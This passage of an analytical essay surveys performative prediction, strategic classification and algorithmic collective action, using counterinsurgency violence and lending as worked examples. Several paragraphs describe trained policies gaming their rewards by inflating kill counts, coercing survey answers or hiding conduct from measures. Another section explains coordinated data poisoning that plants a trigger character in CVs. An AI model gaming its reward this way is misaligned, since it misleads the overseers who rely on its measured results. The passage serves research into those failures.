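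The false cases increased most where courts were weak and where colonels, who had more to gain from promotion than generals, commanded more of the brigades. Acemoglu and colleagues don't regard these comparisons as proof of cause. In one brigade, reported kills fell from 181 a year to 60 after a general took over from a colonel and began investigating. Attacks by guerrillas or paramilitaries did not clearly fall in areas with more colonels. A policy rewarded for removals can apparently raise its score without removing any opponents.

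### Early signs of opposition

People may become hostile well before they join an armed group, so a learner could use a measure of hostility to predict the 30 recruits. The designer can give the policy this measure as an observation to help it choose actions, or include the measure in the reward.

*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) uses a standard method to add an early signal to the reward. Each step's reward gains the term γΦ′ − Φ, where Φ is a score for the present situation and Φ′ is the score for the next one. The paper uses people's perceived utility as Φ. For raids, Φ could be minus the hostility measured in a survey, so a raid that angers people would lower the reward immediately.

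Over time, all these terms cancel except the first and last. If training never ends, the last term shrinks to zero and the best policy stays the same, as Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999. The learner may find that policy sooner, but the method can't fix a reward that counts only removals. In an episode that ends, the last score remains and penalizes the policy for the hostility it leaves behind, which helps when episodes are too short for the recruits to appear.

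A survey can mislead even when people answer honestly. Hirose, Imai and Lyall (2017), in *Can Civilian Attitudes Predict Insurgent Violence?*, surveyed 204 Afghan villages and found that those more favourable to ISAF later suffered more Taliban attacks, probably because the Taliban chose targets partly by their sympathies. A policy that won people over could therefore score worse on a reward that penalised attacks. If the reward instead counted friendly answers, a policy could raise its score by frightening people into giving them or by driving hostile residents out of the survey area. A measure can also leave places out, as the first hamlet ratings in Vietnam did with hundreds of hamlets that the South Vietnamese government had not listed.

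Tips respond faster. Shaver and Shapiro found that in Iraq they fell within a week of the Coalition killing civilians. But tips also fall when there are no insurgents left to report, so a low number can mean either that the policy has succeeded or that people are refusing to inform. If the reward rose with the number of tips, a policy could buy them, and some people would sell false ones or denounce their rivals. Opponents can also block tips, as the Taliban did by ordering mobile phone masts switched off at night to stop villagers from calling.

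Few calls to the police can mean either that there is little crime or that people are unwilling to report it. Ang and colleagues partly solved this problem by dividing calls by gunshots. Cities where more people disliked the police had fewer calls per gunshot, while the total number of calls was almost unrelated to opinion. The ratio has a weakness, since most emergency calls are not about gunfire. After Floyd's murder the number of gunshots more than doubled, which would have halved the ratio even if people had kept calling as before. But total calls also fell by almost a quarter, and the ratio fell about as much when the researchers counted only calls about gunshots.

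A police department rewarded for more calls per gunshot could raise the ratio by moving the microphones to quieter streets, or keep it from falling by hiding its worst conduct. Calls per gunshot fell after the widely reported killing of Michael Brown in 2014, but there was little sign of a fall after killings that attracted less attention. The department would therefore lose reward more reliably for publicity than for violence.

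Askonas suggests that the body count would have remained a useful measure if headquarters had somehow collected it in secret, because officers could not have worked to raise it. The equivalent for a trained policy is to keep at least one indicator out of the reward and have an independent group collect it. The policy then gains nothing by distorting that indicator, though its opponents might still distort it, as insurgents did when they flooded the Iraqi tip lines with threats.

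## What does retraining on the changed population achieve?

When a model stops fitting the world, engineers usually collect fresh data and retrain it. If the model is a policy that creates its own opponents, the fresh data will include recruits who were missing from the old data, but the retrained policy changes the population again and soon needs retraining too. The theory of performative prediction is largely about where this process ends. Under some conditions it settles on one policy, though that policy may be the best response only to the opposition it creates.

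### Stable and optimal policies

Perdomo and colleagues describe a policy by a number or list of numbers, θ, and write D(θ) for the population that results from deploying it. They score policies by a loss, ℓ(z; θ), which is the opposite of a reward and measures how badly policy θ does on a case z. The performative risk of a policy is its average loss over the population it produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

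The policy θ appears twice in this formula, in the loss and in the population. A performatively optimal policy has the lowest PR(θ), so finding one requires accounting for how θ affects both. Each round of retraining varies only the θ in the loss. The new policy θₜ₊₁ has the lowest average loss over D(θₜ), the population left by the previous policy. If retraining returns the same policy, that policy is performatively stable.

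### An example with force

Suppose a government chooses an amount of force θ and then faces opposition z = 1 + 0.5θ. There would be one unit of opposition without any force, and each unit of force creates another half. The loss is

ℓ = ½(θ − z)² + ½z

The squared gap penalizes both too little force, which leaves opponents unchecked, and too much, which wastes resources. The other term is the loss from the opposition itself.

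z is a fixed number in data the government has already collected, so the best choice is θ = z. Retraining therefore matches force to the most recently observed opposition.

| Force | Loss expected from the old data | Opposition after deployment | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.875 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.906 |
| 1.75 | 0.875 | 1.875 | 0.945 |
| 1.875 | 0.938 | 1.938 | 0.971 |
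| Approaching 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The first retraining happens to reach the optimum, a force of 1. Every later one increases the loss, even though it always looks like an improvement based on the current data. At a force of 1, for example, the government sees opposition of 1.5 and calculates that raising its force to match would cut the loss from 0.875 to 0.75. Instead the loss rises to 0.906, because the extra force creates more opposition. With repeated retraining, the force approaches 2 and the loss approaches 1, the same loss as with no force.

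The problem comes from the term ½z, which penalizes opposition. No candidate policy can change the opposition in old data, so this term is the same for all of them, and including it in the training objective doesn't change the forces that retraining produces. If the true loss had no such term, a force of 2 would be optimal, with a loss of zero.

At the stable point, the policy causes half of the opposition, but testing other policies on the current data can't reveal this. Those tests hold opposition at 2, so cutting force to 1 appears to raise the loss from 1 to 1.5. Actually making the cut would lower opposition to 1.5 and the loss to 0.875.

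Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide the effect of a new policy into learning (the change in loss on the present population) and steering (the further change in loss when the population moves). Here learning adds 0.5 to the loss and steering subtracts 0.625. Retraining minimizes only the learning term. They also point out that anyone can check whether a policy is stable using data from the population it produced, whereas checking that it is optimal requires knowing how other policies would do in populations that don't yet exist.

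### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable policy if

ε < m/β

Here ε, the sensitivity of the population, is the most the population can change when the policy changes by one unit. This change is measured as the smallest average distance the cases would have to move to turn one population into the other. Strong convexity, m, is the least rate at which the slope of the loss changes as the policy changes. Smoothness, β, is the most this slope can change when a case moves by one unit.

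The proof compares two deployed policies that differ by d. Their populations differ by at most εd, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most βεd. At the best policy for a population, the slope is zero or the policy is at the edge of the allowed range. The slope changes by at least m for each unit the policy moves, so the best policies for the two populations differ by at most βεd/m. Each retraining therefore multiplies the difference between two policies by at most εβ/m. If this factor is below 1, repeated retraining leads to the same policy from any starting point.

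In the force example, m and β are both 1 and ε is 0.5, so the distance to the stable point halves with each round of retraining. If ε were 0.9, the stable force would be 10 instead of 2, and retraining would need 44 rounds instead of 7 to cover 99% of the distance.

At ε = 1, force rises by one unit every round. At ε = 1.5, it goes 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.1 and so on, and no stable policy exists unless something limits the force. If the limit is 10, retraining raises the force to 10 and keeps it there. A force of 10 is then performatively stable, because it is the closest the government can get to the opposition of 16 that it has created. The loss is 26, compared with 1 for using no force.

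Retraining can also fail to converge at low sensitivity if the loss is not strongly convex, because a small change in the population may then move the best policy from one extreme to the other. And if the population's response jumps, there may be no policy that retraining would leave unchanged. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 if θ is at least ½ and 1 if it is lower, and the loss is the squared gap between θ and the outcome. One could read θ as the level of force used in a place and the outcome as the level of opposition, so that a force of ½ deters all opposition. Retraining then alternates endlessly between no force when there is no opposition and full force when opposition returns. The best policy is to stay at ½, but this looks wasteful in the data because no opposition appears there. So retraining can lead to too little force where force deters people, as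 well as too much where it provokes them.

Above the threshold m/β, a stable policy may exist but be hard to find. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding one, even approximately, is in general as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of a game, a problem that computer scientists believe has no efficient solution. This holds even for a squared loss and a population that responds linearly, as in the force example, which is easy only because its policy is a single number.

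### How far a stable policy can be from the best one

Perdomo and colleagues also proved that stable and optimal policies lie within 2Lε/m of each other, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as a case changes. L is often large, which makes the bound loose. In the force example, with force limited to between 0 and 2, L and the bound are both 2.5, so the bound is wider than the whole range of policies.

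A stable policy can even be the worst one available. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) proved this in *Outside the Echo Chamber* with a loss function that can be read as describing a company promoting a product. The company chooses an amount of promotion between 0 and 10, and the resulting demand is 0.75 times that amount. Profit is promotion times demand, minus half the square of promotion. At a promotion of 10, demand is 7.5 and profit is 25. If the company retrains on this demand, treating it as fixed, it finds that a promotion of 7.5 would be best. But demand then falls to 5.6 and profit to 14. Repeated retraining drives promotion toward zero, the stable policy, where demand and profit are also zero.

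The convergence theorem applies throughout because ε is 0.75 and m and β are both 1. In this example, retraining leads to the worst policy whenever ε is between m/(2β) and m/β, and the resulting loss can be arbitrarily large if the range of policies is wide enough.

Miller and colleagues found that m/2β is also a threshold below which, under a further condition on how the population shifts, the performative risk is convex, meaning that its graph is shaped like a bowl. A designer can then find the optimum by trying slightly different policies and moving towards whichever does better after deployment. Retraining may still miss the optimum. In the force example, the performative risk is convex and lowest at 1, but retraining goes to 2.

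The type of shift matters too. Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, showed that for a loss based only on squared distance, stable and optimal policies coincide if deployment shifts the average of the population and nothing else. They differ if it also changes the spread. When the average rises by μ and the spread by σ for each unit of θ, the loss at the stable point exceeds the lowest possible loss by a factor of

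1 + σ²/(1 − μ)²

When both values are 0.5, the stable policy has twice the loss of the best policy. Force would create this kind of gap if it made opposition less predictable as well as larger. Retraining treats the unpredictability as fixed, although a milder policy would reduce it.

### Adding a penalty

If retraining leads to too much force, an engineer could add a penalty on force to the training objective, a method called regularisation. With a penalty of ½λθ², the best force for fixed data is z/(1 + λ) instead of z. In the force example, setting λ to 0.5 makes retraining converge to 1, the optimum. Kabra and Patel proved that a suitable penalty also makes retraining reach the optimum in their problem.

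But as Kabra and Patel acknowledge, the engineer has to know how the population responds to choose the right penalty. If ε were really 0.25, the same λ of 0.5 would lead to a force of 0.8 and a loss of 0.68, slightly worse than the loss of 0.67 from retraining without a penalty.

A penalty on changing the policy between rounds, by contrast, leaves the stable point where it was, because the penalty is zero when the policy does not change. Force in the example would still approach 2, and with ε above 1 it would still escalate, but more slowly. Kabra and Patel use this penalty to deal with small samples. If each round uses the same number of cases, sampling error in one round feeds into the next and retraining never fully settles. In their simplest model, a feedback strength of 0.9 makes the lasting error more than twice as large as it would be without feedback. A penalty that grows over time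 removes this lasting error.

A large enough penalty on the size of θ can make retraining settle however strong the feedback is. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proved this for outcomes that combine a fixed part, which he calls the stable signal, with a part proportional to the prediction. In the force example, the stable signal is the one unit of opposition that would exist without any force. Retraining converges if ε is less than 1 + λ, and Hardt suggests setting λ to twice the feedback strength. With ε = 2 and λ = 4, force settles at ⅓ and the loss at 1.72, still worse than the loss of 1 from using no force. Hardt aims to recover the stable signal up to a scaling factor, not to find the policy with the lowest loss. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that extra regularisation can also eliminate the equilibria worth finding.

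Hardt's formulas also cover populations in which some people react more strongly than others. Suppose two districts would each have one unit of opposition without force, but sensitivity to force is 0.2 in the first and 0.8 in the second. Retraining without a penalty settles on a force of 1.25 in the first district and 5 in the second, so the people who resent force most get four times as much of it. The optimal force is about 1.1 in the first and zero in the second.

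The most useful result in the paper may be a way to measure the feedback. If the response is linear and constant, two retraining steps are enough to measure it. The first three forces in the example are 0, 1 and 1.5. The second change is half the size of the first, so ε is 0.5, and a government that knows this can calculate the optimum directly. But if underlying opposition rose by 0.25 between the two steps for an unrelated reason, the third force would be 1.75. The government would then estimate ε at 0.75 and wrongly conclude that the best policy is no force at all. This is the old problem of separating people who joined because of the policy from those who would have joined anyway.

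To deal with it, Miller and colleagues first deploy randomly varied policies to estimate how the population responds, and then choose the best policy for the estimated response. In a simulation of credit scoring, this needed a few thousand samples, while a method that searched by trial and error had not fully converged after a million. Deploying random policies is much riskier when the policies involve force than it is in a simulation.

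### Populations that remember

In the basic theory, the population's reaction depends only on the current policy, so a village bombed last year would react to polite patrols as if the bombing had never happened. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the new population depend on the previous one as well as on the policy. In one version, the population moves a fixed fraction of the way towards D(θ) in each period.

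Suppose that opposition in the force example moves a fifth of the way each time:

zₜ = 0.8zₜ₋₁ + 0.2(1 + 0.5θₜ)

If the government holds force constant at any level, opposition eventually reaches the same level as before. But starting from no force, a force of 1 raises opposition only to 1.1 in the first period, compared with 1.5 in the long run. Retraining every period then produces forces of 1, 1.1, 1.19, 1.27 and so on towards 2, so the government escalates in small steps that each look reasonable.

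Reversing course is harder because most of the old opposition remains when a government at the stable point cuts force to the optimal level of 1. The loss jumps from 1 to about 1.36 and stays above 1 for six periods. It takes until the 18th period for the total loss since the change to fall below what it would have been under the old policy. A government that judged the change after a few periods would conclude that restraint had failed.

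Brown and colleagues proved that retraining still converges if ε(1 + β/m) is below 1, where ε now limits the influence of both the previous population and the policy. When m and β are equal, this halves the permitted sensitivity. The condition is stricter because past opposition both persists and leads the government to choose more force. It guarantees convergence in the worst case but isn't always necessary. The example above violates it because 0.8 of the opposition carries over, yet retraining still converges.

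They also considered waiting for the population to settle before each retraining. This lets the engineer see more accurately what each policy does, and can save computation, but it leads to the same stable point.

To aim for the long-run optimum, a designer has to estimate effects that haven't happened yet. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021) do this in *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* by estimating how much the next population depends on the policy and on the present population. In the example, an extra unit of force adds 0.1 to opposition at once, and 0.8 of that effect carries over from each period to the next. The government could therefore calculate the long-run effect, 0.1/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5, without waiting for it to occur.

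These methods work only if grievance fades. If recruits never leave, any constant policy that drives people to join the opposition makes it grow for ever. The population then never settles into a long-run state on which to judge the policy, and Brown and colleagues note that their definition of an optimal policy may no longer apply. A designer would have to add up losses over time instead, as in reinforcement learning.

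### Stability without a limit on sensitivity

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) removes the condition on sensitivity by letting the designer choose at random among several policies. Such a mixture is stable if no single policy would have a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces.

The proof uses regret, the difference between a learner's total loss over many rounds and the total loss of the best single policy on the same data. Some learning methods make the average regret per round shrink towards zero whatever data arrive, even if an adversary picks each case after seeing the current policy. A population that reacts to the policy can be no worse than such an adversary, so the guarantee still holds. If the designer picks one of the policies from the rounds at random, its expected loss exceeds that of the best single policy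 on the same data by at most the average regret.

Suitable methods include gradient descent, which adjusts the policy a little after each round, and retraining on all past data instead of only the latest. In the example where a force of ½ deters everyone, retraining on only the latest data makes the force alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Retraining on all past data makes it converge to ½, which in this example is also the optimum.

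Farina and Perdomo prove the same result for populations with any kind of memory. The theorem still requires a loss for which a no-regret method exists, usually a convex one. Their follow-up paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), gives a non-convex example in which every mixture misses stability by at least ¼.

None of this guarantees a low loss. The definition compares the mixture with other policies on the data the mixture produced, not on the data those policies would have produced. With ε at 1.5 and force limited to 10, a government that retrains on all its past data eventually uses a force of 10 in almost every round. The result is stable by Farina and Perdomo's definition, but its loss is about 26.

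They suggest that their theorem helps explain why common learning methods don't cause runaway feedback loops. But in this example, only the limit on force stops the escalation. They acknowledge that stable solutions can have the highest possible performative risk, and leave open under what conditions stable policies are also optimal.

### Does real backlash satisfy the assumptions?

A finite sensitivity rules out jumps, but many real decisions use cut-offs, which can produce them. Farina and Perdomo give the example of schools in Wisconsin, where students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off can receive extra help. Two students with almost the same score may therefore have quite different prospects. Similarly, the rounding of hamlet scores in Vietnam meant that hamlets with almost the same unrounded score could face different risks of being bombed.

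The population can change gradually even when individuals change abruptly. If scores are well spread out, a slightly different model moves only a few students across the cut-off. Likewise, if everyone has a different breaking point, a slightly harsher policy turns only a few more people into opponents.

The assumption that a small change in policy causes only a small change in opposition is less plausible when many people react to the same event, as they did after the murder of George Floyd. A slightly harsher policy might raise the chance of such an event only slightly, so average opposition across many possible histories would still change smoothly. But an engineer has to retrain on the one history that happened, in which opposition may have jumped.

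Even if the response is smooth, someone still has to measure how strong it is. Brown and colleagues concede that there is no clear way to verify in practice that a population follows a fixed rule, let alone to measure its sensitivity. The Vietnam study gives a rough idea of the difficulty. It estimates about one percentage point of opposition from guerrilla squads for each point of bombing, but anything from 0.2 to 1.9 is plausible. If planners had answered each extra point of guerrilla activity with an extra point of bombing, the bombing would eventually have levelled off if the true value was below 1, but escalated until they had no more aircraft to send if it was above 1.

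## What happens when people respond strategically to a classifier?

In performative prediction, the designer has to measure how the population responds, whereas in strategic classification the designer calculates the response from what people want from a decision and how hard it is for them to change. The calculation assumes a narrow set of motives, which describes loan applicants fairly well but insurgents badly.

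### Committing to a rule

Hardt and colleagues begin with the finding that children whose parents own more books do better at school. If a school used this measure to choose its pupils, parents could buy books that nobody reads. In their game, Jury publishes a classifier, and Contestant may then change their features in response. Both players know what a change costs, and Contestant makes it only if the gain from being accepted exceeds that cost. Jury wants its decision to be correct for Contestant's original features.

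A game in which one player commits first and the other responds is called a Stackelberg game. Brückner and Scheffer had already used one in 2011 to study learning against an adversary. They defined the solution for the examples in the training data. Hardt and colleagues defined it for the whole population, so they also had to prove that a rule learned from a sample would work on new people.

Suppose a lender scores 1,000 applicants, whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and those at 5 or above are qualified. Acceptance is worth 1 to each applicant and raising a score costs 2 per point, so applicants will raise their scores by up to half a point to get a loan. (This assumes that applicants who would just break even also raise their scores.) Raising a score doesn't make anyone more likely to repay.

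| Cutoff | Unqualified people who get in | Accuracy | Qualified people who have to pay | Their total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| 5.25 | 25 | 97.5% | 25 | 6.25 |
| 5.5 | 0 | 100% | 50 | 25 |

With the cutoff at 5, unqualified people who score 4.5 or higher manipulate their scores and get approved. Raising the cutoff to 5.5 puts it out of their reach, but qualified people between 5 and 5.5 now have to manipulate their scores to get approved. Fifty people do so under either cutoff, but under the higher one they are all qualified people who would have had no reason to if the lender had not tried to stop manipulation.

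Finding the best cutoff is easy here because the cost depends on a single score. The designer tries each possible cutoff on labelled examples, counts everyone within reach of it as accepted, and keeps the cutoff with the fewest mistakes. Hardt and colleagues proved that a similar method works whenever the cost of a change is the difference between a value for the new features and a value for the old ones. For arbitrary costs, finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. Anagnostides and colleagues showed that even finding a locally optimal rule, one that no small change would improve, is probably intractable.

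A lender could instead keep the rule secret. Hardt and colleagues consider this unreliable because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from the decisions.

### The burden on honest people

In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define the social burden as the average cost a qualified person must incur to get in. In the example, it is zero at a cutoff of 5 and 0.05 at a cutoff of 5.5, where 500 qualified people incur a total cost of 25. They proved that any rule more accurate than the one that ignores strategic behaviour also imposes a higher burden. They assume that looking more qualified always costs more and that looking less qualified is free.

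A designer can also choose a cutoff between the two extremes. In the table, moving the cutoff halfway removes half of the mistakes and imposes a quarter of the full burden, because it affects half as many qualified people and the average burden on each is half as large.

Repeated retraining also stops at the halfway point. Suppose applicants start each round from their original scores, and the lender later learns who was qualified. At a cutoff of 5, the lender finds a cluster of applicants at exactly 5, almost all unqualified, and raises the cutoff just enough to exclude them. The cluster then re-forms at the new cutoff with slightly more qualified people in it. This repeats until the cutoff reaches 5.25, where half the cluster is qualified and excluding it would no longer improve accuracy. Every cutoff from 5.25 to 5.5 is performatively stable, but only 5.5 is optimal for the lender. Milli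 and colleagues proved that the stable cutoffs form such a range under fairly general conditions, and they see the lower burden as a reason to choose a cutoff below the top of the range.

The burden can also fall unequally. If one group has to pay 4 per point instead of 2, its members can raise their scores by only a quarter of a point. At a cutoff of 5.5, qualified members of this group between 5 and 5.25 stay out, while equally qualified people in the other group get in. Milli and colleagues proved that raising the cutoff widens such gaps. Raising it also widens the gap when costs are equal but the qualified members of one group tend to have lower scores. They found this pattern in 301,536 American credit scores, where black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. They assumed the costs of raising a score and did not measure what anyone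 actually paid.

Robust training can also reduce accuracy substantially. In *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers*, Geary, Gao and Gouk (2025) trained neural networks to predict financial distress from a public set of credit records. An ordinary network was right about 74% of the time when nobody responded to it, and 50% when everyone within reach of a favorable decision changed their features to get it. Training the network to account for these changes lowered the first figure to 62% and raised the second to 54%. Geary and colleagues acknowledge that robust rules force some people to either manipulate their features or accept a wrong decision, and that nobody has found an adequate solution.

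### Lenders and applicants who adapt over time

In the basic game, each side moves once, with full knowledge. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) instead models populations of lenders and applicants in which strategies with above-average payoffs gradually spread. Lenders can be moderate or strict. Good applicants can pay to improve their applications or leave them alone, and bad applicants can improve at a cost of 5 or fake an improvement at a cost of 1. A loan is worth 50 to any applicant. A lender gains 10 from a good loan and loses 50 on a bad one.

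If moderate lenders can't detect fakes and half the applicants are good, every starting point that Couto and colleagues tried ends with all lenders strict, all good applicants paying to improve, and no bad applicants improving. This is the social burden again, though no lender set out to find the most accurate rule.

A second outcome becomes possible when more than five in six applicants are good. Lenders stay moderate, good applicants pay nothing, and bad applicants fake their way in. This outcome is worse for lenders, and it becomes more likely when they retrain faster. With 85% good applicants and a gain of 20 per good loan, the system reaches it from 30% of starting points when lenders and applicants adapt at the same speed, and from 52% when lenders adapt five times as fast. Quick lenders can become moderate before good applicants get used to paying, and then neither side has a reason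 to change. Couto and colleagues note that this doesn't entirely agree with earlier work by Zrnic and colleagues, in which faster updating by a single decision-maker lowered the risk for both sides.

Better detection helps far more than speed. If moderate lenders can always recognise fakes, 96% of starting points lead to moderate lenders, good applicants who need no extra work to qualify, and bad applicants who really improve. But Couto and colleagues concede that perfect detection is a strong assumption. They also modelled strict lenders who explain to rejected applicants how to qualify. Bad applicants then improved, but from most starting points good ones still had to do extra work to qualify.

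### When a change is real

The social burden result assumes that people can change how they look to the lender but not whether they will repay. If raising a score from 4.5 to 5 made someone able to repay, the lender in the example could leave the cutoff at 5 and make no mistakes.

*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that use only causal features, meaning those that affect the outcome. For example, income might affect whether a borrower repays, while education might only correlate with a wealthier background. A classifier that uses education would then encourage people to spend effort on something that won't help them repay. Góis and colleagues proved that a classifier using only causal features can reach zero error after people respond, if everyone whose outcome is uncertain can improve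 enough to remove the uncertainty. They list this demanding condition as a limitation.

In the short term, applicants lose when the lender starts to anticipate their behaviour, because fewer of them get loans. In the long term they can gain because fewer of them default, and a default can mean losing a home. Suppose a loan is worth 1 to each of 100 applicants. A stricter rule leads ten who would have gamed the old rule and defaulted to improve and repay instead. It also excludes five who would have defaulted and two who would have repaid. The seven excluded applicants lose loans worth 7 in total, and the extra effort applicants make is equivalent to losing another 5. Together they lose 12 and avoid 15 defaults, so they gain overall if a default harms the borrower by more than 0.8. Góis and colleagues tested their theory mainly on simulated data, so whether real lending meets this condition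 is an open question.

This result is encouraging for designers who want people to accept their policy. But it depends on people seeing the long-term benefit, and an applicant the lender has just rejected may see only the loss.

### Accuracy from making people worse

A real change in behaviour can also be for the worse. In Penn and Patty (2025), *Classification in Equilibrium*, people choose whether to comply with a standard, and a designer who sees only a noisy score decides whom to reward. The decision is accurate if it rewards everyone who complied and nobody else.

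In one of their examples, 16% of people would comply without any incentive. The best rule that rewards high scores raises compliance to 91% and is right 85% of the time. A rule that rewards only very low scores is right 87% of the time but lowers compliance to 7%. People who comply rarely score that low, so complying reduces their chance of a reward, and most of the 16% stop complying. The rule then punishes nearly everyone and is usually right because hardly anyone complies. In the same way, an army that treated every villager as an enemy could become accurate by turning villagers into enemies.

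Penn and Patty proved that a suitable objective prevents this. The designer must prefer people who comply to people who don't, whichever decision they receive, and must not prefer wrong decisions for both kinds of people. Accuracy fails the first condition because a designer who maximizes it gets credit for punishing someone who did not comply but none for punishing someone who did. The equivalent in the stock equation would be to reward a policy for having few opponents as well as for identifying them correctly.

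This model comes closest to recruitment among the strategic classification models described here, because the rule changes people's actual behavior. But they stop complying because it no longer benefits them, and they don't want to harm the designer.

### Groups that grow or shrink

People can also respond by leaving. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2025) models a service whose users benefit from accurate predictions. Groups that get more accurate predictions than others grow, perhaps because satisfied users invite their friends, and groups that get less accurate predictions shrink.

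If the designer trains the model once and never updates it, the group with the highest accuracy eventually makes up almost all of the users. Suppose two groups start at the same size, and the model is 90% accurate on one and 80% accurate on the other. Each round, a group's size is multiplied by a factor proportional to its accuracy. After ten rounds the first group makes up 76% of users, and overall accuracy has risen from 85% to 87.6%. The model seems to have improved only because the mix of users changed, as with the media outlet that drove away its moderate users.

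Retraining often harms the smaller group, because the model fits whichever group supplies most of the data. Saig and Rosenfeld proved that even with unlimited data and computing power, one group still tends to dominate. The groups may be able to coexist at some exact balance, but a small disturbance would make one grow while the other shrinks. The imperfections of ordinary training, such as limited data and label errors, can make coexistence stable.

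Groups that coexist receive equal accuracy. An auditor who finds equal accuracy might therefore be looking at a fair system, or at one that its worst-served users have already left.

Unlike the lender's game, this theory includes a population whose make-up depends on the policy and carries over from one period to the next. But people who leave disappear from the model, and Saig and Rosenfeld do not consider what happens if some of them come back to attack the service.

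### Acting together

A single user can hardly influence a model trained on millions of people's data, but a coordinated group can. Moritz Hardt and colleagues introduced a theory of this, called algorithmic collective action, in 2023. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) restates its main result and extends it. In the paper's experiments, members of a group put a particular character after every 20 words of their CVs and label the CVs with a chosen occupation. The group succeeds if a model trained on the data assigns that occupation to any CV with the pattern.

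If the classifier fits its data perfectly and members can change both the text and the label, then in the worst case

success rate ≥ 1 − q(1 − α)/α

where α is the share of users taking part and q is how often the pattern occurs without them. If one CV in 10,000 has the pattern anyway, a group of 0.1% of users can count on a success rate of at least 90%. If one in 100 has it, even 10% of users can count on only 91%. A small group can therefore do well by choosing a signal that nobody else uses.

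Members who can't change the labels have a harder task. If the chosen occupation could have a probability as low as 10% for some CVs, the guarantee for the group of 0.1% falls from 90% to 10%. These guarantees are lower limits, so a group may do better in practice.

A group's success also depends on how many of its members make mistakes. In the experiments, some members used the wrong character or put it in the wrong place, which in some cases cut the success rate from 100% to just under 60%. A group of 0.25% of users in which 10% of its members made mistakes did better than a group twice as large in which 40% did.

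Groups can also interfere with one another. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, 2025), two groups that could each succeed almost every time alone saw their success rates fall to nearly 25% when they acted at once. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, derived a guaranteed minimum success rate for a group acting alongside any number of others. This minimum falls when other groups use similar signals for different ends, and it falls further when those groups are larger. If a rival's members produce the group's signal 10% of the time, a rival of equal size lowers the minimum by about 10 percentage points, and one five times as large lowers it by about 50. Groups with the same target don't weaken each other in this way.

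A designer who sees little effect on a model can't conclude that few people are trying to influence it, because the efforts of two large groups may be cancelling each other out. That might change if the groups agreed on a target.

### People who want the designer to fail

Almost everyone in these models wants something that the designer could give them. Hardt and colleagues deliberately avoided the zero-sum games of early research on adversarial learning, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. They point out that such games don't suit college admissions, where a good student and a good college both benefit from a match. An insurgent or a saboteur is much closer to the zero-sum case. Karan, Karahalios and colleagues describe such a group, the "broad based demoter", which wants a system to perform badly for everyone, but they leave it out of their experiments.

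Recruitment is a move from one kind of motive to the other, and a model would first have to change the payoffs to represent it. Suppose each applicant in the lender's example gains an extra w whenever the lender makes a mistake about them. For ordinary applicants, w is zero. If w is 0.5 for everyone, unqualified people will pay up to 1.5 to get in, because they also gain from fooling the lender. Qualified people will pay only up to 0.5, because a wrongful rejection gives them some satisfaction.

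At a cutoff of 5.5, 25 unqualified people now get loans and 25 qualified people are refused, so accuracy is back to 95%. No other cutoff does better, because unqualified people always raise their scores by half a point more than qualified people do, and about 50 applicants fall within any half-point. The robust rule worked only because both groups wanted the loan equally and neither cared what happened to the lender.

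This would be recruitment only if w also depended on the policy. It might start at zero and rise for people the policy harms, and perhaps for their relatives. The social burden would then matter to the lender as well as to applicants, because raising the cutoff to stop manipulation might turn honest people against the lender.

The burden of acting would have to change too. In the standard game, altering a feature carries a fixed burden, and nobody takes on more than acceptance is worth. An insurgent risks prison or death, and the policy itself largely determines that risk. Harsher measures could increase both the desire to fight and the danger of fighting, so the number who fight could rise or fall. This would fit the rise and then fall in attacks that Eastin and Gade found in Iraq. Opponents also have choices that no change of features can represent, such as hiding a fighter or no longer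 passing on tips.

Finally, the model would need to include each person's decision to join. The theory of collective action treats the size of each group as given, though *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) notes the problem of free-riding, in which people leave the work to others because they will benefit anyway. In the CV example with a million users, a group of 0.1% has 1,000 members. One more member raises the guaranteed success rate by about a hundredth of a percentage point. That would hardly justify any effort, let alone danger, so a person who cared only about the result would not join.

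Real recruits must therefore have other reasons, such as revenge, loyalty to friends or pressure from neighbours, and some of these grow stronger as more people join. A model with such reasons could have a tipping point, below which a movement dies out and above which it grows without further provocation. The designer would then need to know how many opponents already existed, as well as how each person would respond to the policy. A wish for revenge is also much harder to quantify than the value of a loan to an applicant, which a lender can reasonably estimate.

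## What is the best policy when the population's response is known?

If a government knew exactly how many people each use of force would turn against it, it could calculate its best policy in advance instead of searching for it by retraining. Optimal control, the branch of mathematics for such problems, looks for the course of action with the best total outcome over time. *Optimizing counter-terror operations* (Caulkins, Grass and colleagues, 2008) applies it to a government that can fight a terrorist organisation with "fire" or "water". Fire means tactics that hurt bystanders, such as drone strikes and indiscriminate checkpoints, which remove many terrorists but also help the organisation recruit. Water means tactics such as arresting suspects on good intelligence, which are slower and more expensive but do not help the organisation recruit.

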